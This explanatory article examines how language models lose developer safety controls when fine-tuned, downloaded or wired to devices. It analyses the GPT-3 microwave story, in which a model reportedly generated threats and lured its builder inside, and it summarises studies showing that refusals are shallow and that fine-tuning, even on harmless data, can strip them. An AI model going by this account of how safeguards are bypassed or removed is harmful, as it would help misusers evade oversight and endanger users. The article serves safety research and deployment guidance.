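# Dual-use risks of language models fine-tuned and deployed outside the developer's safety controls

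## Where a provider's safety controls sit

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta develop these models, and people use them to draft letters, write software, look things up and, increasingly, operate other programs and machines. The same abilities can help fraudsters and hackers, so developers limit what their models will do and who may use them. Someone who retrains a model, downloads a copy of it or connects it to an appliance can lose some of these safeguards, often without meaning to.

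### What a model is, and three ways to steer it

A language model consists of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another through many layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains that training software sets the weights by showing the model billions of examples and adjusting the connections when it makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a file. Running the model requires this file and enough computing power, so anyone who lacks either needs someone else to run it for them. Many companies sell that service through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the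 provider's servers. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and change.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, for instance by having people rank alternative answers and then adjusting the weights to favour the kind people prefer. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, is part of this later work and makes comparatively small adjustments to what the model has already learned.

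Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 characters of English. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. Both the user's messages and the model's replies count toward it. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* gives one size as 200,000 tokens, or roughly 700,000 characters, though sizes differ between models. Text in the window affects the answer the model is generating but does not change the model's weights.

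A veterinary practice that wants a model to answer its clients' questions could adapt one in three ways. With prompting, it puts written instructions before each question. With retrieval, it keeps its leaflets and price lists in a document store, and software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. With fine-tuning, it trains the model further on several thousand of its own past replies, so that the model picks up the practice's manner and habits. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Prompting can still get round safety training, and Bengio and colleagues mention a public exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks of this kind on leading models. But the effect of a prompt attack ends with the conversation, while a fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour for every user and every question until someone replaces the file.

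Adapting an existing model is common because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A clinic, a law firm or a community that speaks a minority language starts from a model that someone else has paid to develop.

### Dual use

A dual-use technology can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a language model might examine a web server's code and report a flaw that would let an outsider in. The server's maintainer can use the report to write a patch, but an intruder who gets the same report first can use it to break in. The two people's requests, and the answers they receive, may be identical, in which case a control that relies only on the text must either refuse both people or help both. Telling them apart requires other information, such as who holds the account, what else they have asked for, or whether they have permission to test the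 server.

Developers cannot easily solve this by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering the training text can limit capabilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. Refusals can also hinder defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Many of the signatories build, host or sell services around open-weight models, so the letter is advocacy, but its point about defenders seems right. The letter also concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions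 are hard to trace.

### The four locations

Some of a provider's safety controls are part of the model, and others are part of the system built around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A person who obtains only the model does not get the system's controls.

Some of a provider's safety controls are in the model's weights. Safety training changes the same weights that store what the model knows about grammar and chemistry. The choice of training text also shapes them, since a model that never saw certain material will be less able to help with it. These controls are copied with the model file and need no server or staff, but they only make harmful output less likely. Developers train models to resist known attacks and attackers find new ones, which Bengio and colleagues describe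 as a continuing game of cat and mouse.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can place filters before and after it, inspect the intermediate reasoning that some models produce, log unusual activity and shut a session down. These serving controls are imperfect against people who study how to defeat them, but the provider can change them overnight for every user at once, which is not true of safety training. The provider can also replace the model itself this quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to reach the copies people already have.

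Some controls apply to the customer's account. Customers of an API agree to terms of use, and a provider may check their identity, review what they plan to do and ban them if they break the rules. These controls give the provider some knowledge of the person asking, which was missing in the software-flaw example. They depend heavily on the model running on the provider's servers, because a provider can only act on conduct it can see. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that people reach only through the developer's own interface, so that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. A licence attached to a downloaded model may contain the same prohibitions as an API's terms, but nobody monitors how the model is used.

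**The device.** When a model's output operates a physical device, such as the kitchen microwave that a hobbyist connected to GPT-3 in 2022, the device or its controller can have its own limits, such as a maximum temperature, a cut-off switch or a short list of permitted commands. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, provided that its commands cannot alter them. The closest software equivalent is sandboxing, which restricts what a model can affect, for instance by barring it from posting to the internet or editing files. Bengio and colleagues caution that developers cannot always use sandboxing where a system must act directly in the world, as a model operating a machine must. The model needs some freedom to act for the connection to be useful.

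### What survives in each arrangement

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Four arrangements are enough here to distinguish the controls, and a fifth covers the machine the model runs on. The table shows what happens to the original developer's controls in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Safety training (weights) | Serving controls (servers) | Account controls (account) | Device controls (machine) |
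|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through an API | Remains | Remain | Remain | Not relevant |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Weakens, by an amount that varies | Remain; the provider can also screen the training text | Remain | Not relevant |
| Downloaded weights, run unchanged | Remains as released | Vanish, unless whoever runs the model supplies new ones | Vanish, apart from any licence terms | Not relevant |
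| Downloaded weights, fine-tuned | Weakens or vanishes | Vanish, with the same exception | Vanish, apart from any licence terms | Not relevant |
| Any of these, connected to a machine | As in the row that applies | As in the row that applies, but filters examine text and not its physical effect | As in the row that applies | Remain, if the machine has them and the model cannot override them |

Fine-tuning through an API is the contested row in the table. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), which draws on tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, both now old models, concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning API comes much closer to an open one in risk, and that policymakers should worry less about the distinction. This is a fair reading of the table's first column, since further training can wear away refusals whether or not the customer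 holds the model file. It is less convincing for the other columns, because the provider still runs the altered model on its own machines and can filter its output or close the account. Some providers also don't offer the service. Anthropic states that the Claude API does not currently include fine-tuning, though customers may ask about it.

Downloading a model, by contrast, removes the controls in two columns at once, even if nobody alters the weights. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company that runs them in the cloud, and that company can add its own filters and terms. A firm that runs the weights on its own hardware can do the same, but there is no assurance that either will. Developers often release filters alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues call these filters valuable but note that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

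The lack of provider monitoring is also much of the reason people want the weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, which matters to a medical-records office that is not allowed to send its files to a third party. Outside researchers can also test a model for flaws that its developer missed.

The table assumes that the developer published the weights on purpose. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the model would belong in the lower rows, but the developer would not have prepared it for release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

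### Three kinds of actor

The same arrangement carries different risks in different hands, and a control that stops one person may be irrelevant to another.

Stanford HAI found that fine-tuning on even harmless, widely used training sets weakened refusals to some extent, so a customer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A veterinary practice, for example, might fine-tune a model on its own letters and check that its answers about worming tablets are correct. It would have no reason to check whether the model still refuses requests that no client of a vet would make. It would also be unlikely to notice weaker refusals, because the model may still do its job just as well. A ban or an identity check would not prevent this, since the practice has broken no rule and would pass any check. Testing the model's safety after fine-tuning as well as before it would help.

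A careless deployer may not have trained anything. It may take an open-weight model, put it in front of staff or customers, and assume that it comes with the protections of a commercial chatbot. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote for such organisations the same year. The two companies warn that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and that a stranger may already have modified the copy an organisation finds online. They advise using a cryptographic signature to check that the file matches the one the developer published before testing the model's behaviour, because behavioural tests cannot establish which model it is. The deployer then has to rebuild the controls a provider would have run: input filters, output moderation, limits on access and request rates, and human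 oversight. Both companies have products to sell in this market, but their advice agrees with what Casper and colleagues describe in their research. Deployers can also be careless after they start using a model, because nothing obliges them to replace the old version when the developer corrects a fault.

A deliberate misuser, by contrast, can choose how he gets access to a model. If one provider's API blocks him, he can try another, or download weights and run the model where nobody sees him. Controls that depend on cooperation, such as a licence, an optional filter or a request to update, do not constrain him, and safety training delays him only until he has the means to undo it. Bengio and colleagues observe that obstacles still deter some misuse, because many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip safeguards from a model, and that hosting sites significantly hinder casual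 offenders when they take a model down. More motivated offenders find a copy elsewhere.

One model can pass through all three groups. For example, an enthusiast fine-tunes an open-weight model for a harmless purpose and posts the result, a small company builds a service on it without testing it, and a customer discovers that it will answer anything. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often result from many such stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

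## The GPT-3 microwave: what was built and what is known

In April 2022 Lucas Rizzotto, a Brazilian who makes humorous videos about the machines he builds, announced that he had put a language model into a kitchen microwave and that the microwave had then tried to kill him. The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in mid-2020 and which customers could use only through the company's API. Rizzotto connected the microwave to the model through that API and never had the weights, so OpenAI kept whatever serving and account controls it had at the time. It is harder than most of the press coverage suggested to establish how much of the story is true and whether the project tested those controls at all.

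### Rizzotto's account

As a child, Rizzotto had an imaginary friend called Magnetron, who was the family microwave. He imagined Magnetron as an English gentleman, born in 1895, who had fought in the First World War, emigrated, written poetry and become an expert at the computer game StarCraft. In a 23-post Twitter thread, Rizzotto described how he bought a smart microwave from Amazon and replaced its controller with his own. The Next Web's *An inventor resurrected his imaginary friend with AI* (2022) identified the replacement as a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap hobbyist computer. With a microphone and a speaker attached, the oven could pick up his voice, send the words to OpenAI and read the reply aloud. He also connected GPT-3 to the oven's API, the interface through which software controls it, so that a spoken request would still start it.

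The hardware is the least doubtful part of the story. The Register (2013) covered a hobbyist named Broadbent who had wired a Raspberry Pi into a microwave and replaced the control panel. He also added a scanner and a food database so that the oven could heat each item correctly. By 2022, converting speech to text and back was routine.

Next, Rizzotto wrote a 100-page life story for Magnetron. Stealth Optional's *YouTuber gives Microwave AI personality, claims it tried to murder him* reports that the writing took six weeks. The document covered the war, the death of Magnetron's whole family and Rizzotto's childhood conversations with the oven. Rizzotto reported that the finished machine brought up these memories without any cue from him. Sputnik International's *Man Puts an AI Brain in a Microwave* (2022) gives the example of Rizzotto's boyhood fear of asking a girl to a school dance.

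By his account, most of the conversations went smoothly, but the output sometimes turned violent. Felton (2022), in *Man Resurrects Childhood Imaginary Friend Using AI*, quoted several passages from the video, including a memory of corpses piled two floors high, a love poem that ended in a death threat, and a plan to decorate a castle with Rizzotto's bones. When a supporter sent in a question about what was on Magnetron's mind, the reply was the word "revenge" repeated over and over. Other replies praised Hitler and called for the eradication of Americans.

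The model then generated a request for Rizzotto to get into the microwave, with the explanation that it had something to show him and it would be fun. He opened the door, closed it and told the model that he was inside. The microwave switched on. When he asked why, the model generated the reply that Magnetron had wanted to hurt him as he had hurt Magnetron by abandoning it for years. He apologised, to no effect, and shut the microwave down. He was never in danger, because an adult does not fit in a kitchen microwave and a door interlock keeps it from running while open.

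### The evidence for it

All of this comes from the man who built the machine, a professional entertainer. He ends his thread by asking readers to share it, watch the full video and support him on Patreon, because the project was expensive and needed more attention. He stood to gain from a striking story, though that doesn't make his account false.

Rizzotto has also been fairly open about staging some of the video. He told Sputnik International, a Russian state outlet, that the conversations were real but that he had cut them down for time and humour, and had added fake newscasts and an escape to Uganda so that viewers would question what was real. TooFab (2022) also reported that he had edited parts of the video for dramatic effect but insisted that the interactions were genuine. The Next Web found some of the story too good to be true. A day after publishing, it added Rizzotto's assurance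 that the entire project was real, but this is not independent confirmation. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger who linked to the thread, wrote that he had no way of knowing whether any of it was true, but that it was a good cautionary tale anyway. His first point seems right, but the second is more doubtful because the lesson to draw from the tale depends on which parts of it happened.

The editing matters more than the fake newscasts, because viewers can recognise a joke about Uganda but cannot tell how many replies Rizzotto left out, or what he had typed or said beforehand to set up a scene. He talked to the machine for weeks, according to Stealth Optional, and the request to enter the oven might have come up once in ten conversations or once in a thousand.

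Two outsiders gave Sputnik International their opinions, though the outlet does not report that either had examined the oven. Hans Hansen, the head of a company called Brand3D, thought Rizzotto had arranged the inputs to get a malicious result, and called it a case of garbage in, garbage out. Bertha Kgokong, a software developer who makes videos about GPT-3, called the video "100% fake". She argued that nobody could create a personality from a model already trained on text from all over the web, and that OpenAI's restrictions would have blocked the replies. Her first argument is weak. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host wrote a short introduction in which he was interviewing an artificial intelligence called GPT-3, and the model continued the interview in that role. A character is one of the easier things to get from a program that continues text, which is compatible with Kgokong's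 own description of GPT-3 as a glorified autocomplete. Assessing her second argument requires a closer look at what OpenAI's restrictions were.

The Israeli science site Hayadan, by contrast, declared the story completely true because it was consistent with what people knew about the technology. That consistency shows only that the story was possible. The same article says the microwave's switching on may have been an exaggeration or the effect of a stray command.

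The accounts also differ on some details. In his thread, Rizzotto wrote that he and his imaginary friend had been separated for 20 years and that the training data mentioned this, but the figure is 15 in the reply that Felton transcribed from the video. This discrepancy tells us little, because language models easily get numbers wrong. The timing of the supposed attack matters more. According to Stealth Optional, the oven started as soon as Rizzotto confirmed that he was inside, whereas Rizzotto wrote only that it happened "later". An immediate start would suggest that the model's reply triggered the oven, while a delay would make it more plausible that a misheard voice command or a person did.

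None of these reports explains how generated text became an instruction to the oven. The model might have produced a command that the controller recognised, or the controller might have reacted to certain words in the conversation, whoever spoke them. A complete log of the text sent between the oven and OpenAI, and of the controller's commands, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Rizzotto told Sputnik International that he meant to open-source Magnetron, which would have let others check at least the design. The coverage cites no published code, full transcript or inspection by anyone else.

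The story became more alarming in retelling. Inverse's *He re-created his imaginary friend with AI* retold it without mentioning that Rizzotto had only pretended to enter. The OECD's *AI-Powered Microwave Attempts to Harm Creator in Malfunction Incident*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports that the oven turned on "while he was inside" and classifies the event as direct harm to a person's health. Software generated the entry's text, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. But a researcher who counted such entries would include an injury that nobody suffered and that the supposed victim never claimed. The AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue, was stricter with an earlier case. It had listed a newspaper column that GPT-3 generated for the *Guardian* in September 2020, which included threats to destroy humankind, but *Incident 85* now classifies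 the column as only an "issue" because it does not meet the database's current criteria.

### Whether anyone fine-tuned the model

Rizzotto's 100 pages are a personal corpus, a body of text about one person or character. He wrote that he would "train" GPT-3 on them, called them training data and reported testing the machine once the training was done. Read literally, this describes fine-tuning. But his other accounts describe prompting. He described the step as writing a book and then telling GPT-3 that it was all real, and in the video, as The Next Web quoted it, he called GPT-3 "an extension of the prompt we give it".

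The 100-page life story was too long to fit in GPT-3's context window. At roughly 300 to 500 words per typed page, it would run to between 30,000 and 50,000 words, or 40,000 to 67,000 tokens, since a GPT-3 token averaged about three quarters of an English word. The original GPT-3 had a window of about 2,000 tokens, and the newest version on sale in April 2022 had about 4,000, so the story was between 10 and 33 times too long. The larger window could hold only six to ten pages, and fewer in practice because the conversation and the reply shared the space. Rizzotto estimated that a tenth of the memories concerned the war, and those ten pages alone would have filled the larger window.

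So he cannot have pasted the whole book in front of each conversation. He could have paid OpenAI to fine-tune a copy of GPT-3 on all of it, a service the company began offering in 2021. He could have used retrieval, with the book as the document store. Or he could have put only a summary or a few chosen pages at the top of every conversation. He might also have combined these methods.

The violence would have a somewhat different origin under each method. If the model was fine-tuned, the war would make up a tenth of what it had learned about Magnetron and could affect its replies on any subject. If it used retrieval, a question about the past would add text about the trenches to the prompt, but a question about dinner probably would not. If Rizzotto selected five pages, the character would depend mostly on which ones he picked, and Hansen's suspicion that Rizzotto had set the scene would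 be more plausible.

Rizzotto's use of "train" does not show whether he fine-tuned GPT-3, because people used the word loosely for that model. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with it early on, explained that one does not train it in the normal way but writes prompts to teach it what one wants. The microwave's ability to bring up a school dance is easiest to explain by retrieval or selection, which put the actual passage in the prompt, but fine-tuning might also produce it, particularly if the editing removed the failures. Anyone who cites the microwave as a case of fine-tuning gone wrong is therefore assuming that Rizzotto fine-tuned the model, which his own words do not confirm.

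### OpenAI's controls at the time

GPT-3 in its original form was a base model, trained only to predict the next word. It had not been trained to refuse violent requests, so there was no such training for Rizzotto's biography to undo. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, OpenAI later trained versions on examples of instructions and made these the default in its API in January 2022. The new versions were more helpful and somewhat less offensive, but they lacked the extensive refusal training that later chatbots received, and customers could still choose a base model.

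It is unclear which kind Rizzotto used. If he fine-tuned a model, it would have been a base model, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service covered only those, and it would have had no learned refusals for his 100 pages to weaken. If he instead prompted one of the newer versions, its training stayed intact but did not prevent the threats. Either way, the microwave is not an example of fine-tuning removing a model's safety training, although people might naturally take it as one.

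OpenAI's main serving control was a content filter, a separate model that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. A customer's software had to send text to the filter and decide how to act on the result, so a developer who skipped that step received the raw output. There is no report of whether Rizzotto used the filter. It might well have caught the death threat in the love poem. It was less likely to catch the invitation to climb into the oven, because a promise to show somebody something fun contains no violent words. Hayadan made a similar point, that even the smartest filter could not have worked out that the text came from a microwave.

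OpenAI relied heavily on account controls. In The Pudding (2021), an OpenAI employee described access to GPT-3 as gated through an API with strict use-case guidelines. OpenAI dropped its waiting list that November, which fits Rizzotto's remark that GPT-3 had gone public a few months before his project. Its content rules stayed in force, and it reviewed applications before customers launched them to the public. A microwave that one man talked to at home was not obviously a public launch, so a review may never have come up.

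Kgokong's second argument, made to Sputnik International, was that there was "definitely no way" the replies had come from OpenAI's API, because a user who generated such material would get a warning or lose the account. OpenAI did have such restrictions, but prohibiting material in the terms of use does not prevent the model from generating it. GPT-3 had already generated the threats in the *Guardian* column. OpenAI's best-known dispute with a customer in this period also suggests that enforcement could be slow.

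### Project December

The customer was Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he designed a website called Project December in September 2020, where visitors could chat with characters played by GPT-3 or create their own. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that the underlying technology only completed text, and that his own software turned this into a conversation with what seemed to be a conscious entity. Futurism also used the terms loosely when it wrote that users could "fine-tune or train" their chatbots, since the site opened before OpenAI offered its customers a general fine-tuning service.

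One user, Joshua, made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. NextDraft's *Joshua, Would You Like to Play a Game?* quotes Jason Fagone's account in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, in which Joshua realises that no rule stops him from simulating real people. Futurism reported that when OpenAI learned of the project, it told Rohrer to either dilute it to prevent possible misuse or close it. Rohrer posted the company's email on 1 September 2021 and called it a death sentence for Samantha, the site's friendliest character. NDTV quoted his complaint that he had never dealt with such unimaginative people. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI's decision not to renew his access and dismissed the project as snake oil.

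The outcome shows that OpenAI could enforce its account controls against Rohrer because he depended on its servers. But it acted only after the site had been running for about a year, and by then at least one person had used it for the purpose that made it controversial. A private appliance is much harder to notice than a public website that imitates the dead. Rizzotto's project may have been riskier in one respect, since its output could operate a machine, but it had a single user and imitated nobody real. None of the coverage mentions a response from OpenAI to his project, even after the thread had spread widely.

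### Whether the model "wanted" to kill

Rizzotto's explanation was that Magnetron had taken the long silence for abandonment, decided he was the villain and wanted him dead. He also suggested that its war memories might have given it something like post-traumatic stress. He said some of this playfully, but several outlets repeated it seriously, and Stealth Optional credited the oven with "strategic reasoning".

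A simpler reading is that GPT-3 was continuing a story. The text it was given was about a traumatised soldier, now in the body of a microwave, whose only friend had deserted him. Revenge is a likely next development in such a story, and the oven is the obvious weapon. Inviting a victim closer with a promise of fun is also familiar from horror fiction. When Rizzotto shut the door and announced that he was inside, he added to the story, and the obvious continuation was for the microwave to turn on. If the controller accepted commands from the model, that continuation also turned on the real oven.

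Conversation makes this stronger. Clearer Thinking explained that a GPT-3 user normally feeds each new piece of output back in as input so that the text can continue. One threat in the conversation therefore makes another more likely. The repeated "revenge" also fits this explanation, because models of that generation tended to get stuck repeating a word, which looks like obsession when the word is menacing.

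Magnetron's confession adds very little evidence of a wish to murder. Asking Magnetron why it had done that presupposed a motive, and the backstory contained one. Felton thought it likely that Rizzotto had mentioned the long gap himself, either at the start or during a conversation, in which case the answer repeated his own material. Rohrer had written Samantha to be warm and curious, and when he told her that OpenAI was forcing him to shut her down, she replied with a long "Nooooo!" and complained that she would never understand humans. Both replies are what a screenwriter would have given the character. It would be odd to take Magnetron's as evidence of a wish to murder without also taking Samantha's as evidence of a fear of death.

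The simpler reading, that the backstory explains the invitation, could be wrong. Someone could test it by running the scene a few hundred times with the war and the abandonment in the backstory, then without them, and counting how often the invitation appeared. If it came up just as often from a contented Magnetron with no grudge, the backstory would not be the explanation. Researchers have since studied whether a character's traits spread beyond the text that describes them, but nobody reported such a test on the microwave. Rizzotto planned a companion oven with a less violent past, which TooFab named as Fifi, but one more edited video would have been a weak comparison.

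For a person standing next to the oven, whether the model had real intentions or was only continuing a story matters less than it might seem. If the connection worked as Rizzotto described, a continuation of a story could start a real appliance and heat anything inside it. Deleting the war from Magnetron's biography might have made such a continuation rarer, but the controller would still have acted on any that occurred.

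## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Unlike the GPT-3 models available to Rizzotto, later chat models have learned to refuse many requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the training text is harmless, partly because of what fine-tuning optimises and partly because of how developers teach models to refuse.

### What the training rewards

The customer supplies pairs, each with a request $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should give. Training adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the desired answers:

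$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after request $x$. The right-hand side splits each answer into tokens, because a model generates one token at a time and each prediction depends on the request and the tokens before it. A desired token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to an answer's loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The loss therefore falls as the model assigns more probability to the customer's wording.

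The fine-tuning loss does not depend on whether the model keeps its old refusals. If a veterinary practice fine-tunes a model on 3,000 of its past replies, every term in the loss concerns a reply to a pet owner. Two versions of the model that write the same replies to pet owners have the same loss, even if only one of them refuses to help a fraudster. Because refusals share their weights with everything else the model does, an update that improves the replies can also change the refusals.

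In a hypothetical example, a model refuses a certain harmful request 98% of the time. Its log-odds of refusing, the natural logarithm of the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of any other answer, are then about 4. If fine-tuning on unrelated text lowers the log-odds by 5, they become −1 and the model refuses only 27% of the time. A second model with log-odds of 8 refuses 99.97% of the time, and after the same shift it still refuses 95% of the time. Before fine-tuning, a test with 330 such requests would find about six harmful answers from the first model and probably none from the second. A customer could easily overlook that small gap, even though it leads to the much larger one after fine-tuning.

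### Why refusals are easy to dislodge

Safety training could teach a model to turn away from harm at any point in an answer. In practice it mostly changes the opening words, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and measured at every token of the answer how far the two versions' predictions differed. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

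$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the safety-trained version of the model, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base version. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. For both models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version predicted the next token much as the base version would, and it often completed the answer.

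In the reverse experiment, the researchers started the base models' answers with a short apology and refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. People rarely write an apology and refusal and then provide what they just refused, and the base models had already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore get most of its result by making a few opening words more likely.

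The usual training methods do little to prevent this shortcut. People who write example answers do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Training that scores the model's own answers has a similar gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful text that could be penalized.

Shallow refusals are also easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, tracked the changes token by token, and found the largest ones at the start of the answer. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six weight updates. They think the opening tokens may also matter when the data is harmless. A plausible reason is that a customer's examples nearly always begin by answering the question, so training on them makes the model more likely to start with a direct answer in general.

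*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several other explanations for the fragility, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that a model tends to revert to what it learned in its much larger original training, and that the damage depends on how closely the customer's data resembles the safety data. These are compatible with the explanation that refusals are shallow, and more than one may be true.

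There is also evidence that some of what safety training teaches survives fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that safety behaviours move to less influential parts of the model, where a repair might recover them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer continues, even though the model does not stop. Refusals can also be trained to hold beyond the first few tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with a standard method.

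### The 2023 experiments

Much of this research followed tests on two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned both models and then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

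"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" tested three kinds of training data. The first consisted of openly harmful requests and answers. The second contained no toxic wording but trained the model to adopt an obedient identity. The third consisted of ordinary datasets that many developers use: Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is about images.

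| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful (100 examples) | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Obedient identity (highest rate reached) | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

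The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

The first row attracted the most attention because a very small amount of data undid most of the safety training that OpenAI and Meta had put great effort into. The last three rows matter more to an honest customer. A single pass through the Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate nearly sixfold, and Llama-2's safety deteriorated under the settings its developer recommended. More aggressive settings generally did more damage.

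The damage also varied by category. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories after harmless fine-tuning. A customer who checked only whether the model still refused violent requests could therefore have missed much of the change.

### Newer models and unstable measurements

The effect has persisted since then. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety questions. They produced 150 fine-tuned models and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original.

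They also tested whether the loss of safety came from the new content or from the training process itself. They kept the questions from both datasets, had the Llama model write its own answers, and then fine-tuned it on those. The model lost far less of its safety than it did with the datasets' original answers, and with the Dolly questions it even became slightly safer for a while. So the unfamiliar content or style of the answers seems to be the main cause. This is a problem for customers, since most of them fine-tune a model to get it to write something it would not write already.

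*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on database code weakened safety more than fine-tuning on school maths. After five passes through the data, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 7.6% with maths and to 28.5% with code. After 20 passes, it was 14.5% with maths and 45.0% with code. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern but had higher rates before fine-tuning. According to the paper's analysis, the weight changes that preserve safety lie in a narrow set of directions, and the changes that improve maths or code often point partly the opposite way, so the damage builds up.

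*RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found substantial losses of safety after maths training in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, although harmful data did more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound. But an earlier Gemma model, Gemma-1.1-7B, barely changed in 2024 tests by Qi and colleagues. Its harmfulness rate was 1.8% before fine-tuning and at most 2.9% after training on harmless summaries, database code or maths, a difference of about four answers in 330. Llama-2 reached 23.4% after training on the same summaries. A customer therefore can't assume that one model will react as another did, even within the same family.

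It is harder to measure how much fine-tuning weakens safety training than to show that it does. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. At one stage of training, the Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. The same trained model can also give different answers to the same request. When asked twice for an insult against Asian students, one model refused and scolded the user the first time, then produced xenophobic abuse the second. If a developer tests two remedies once each and one scores a few points better, the difference may be due to chance.

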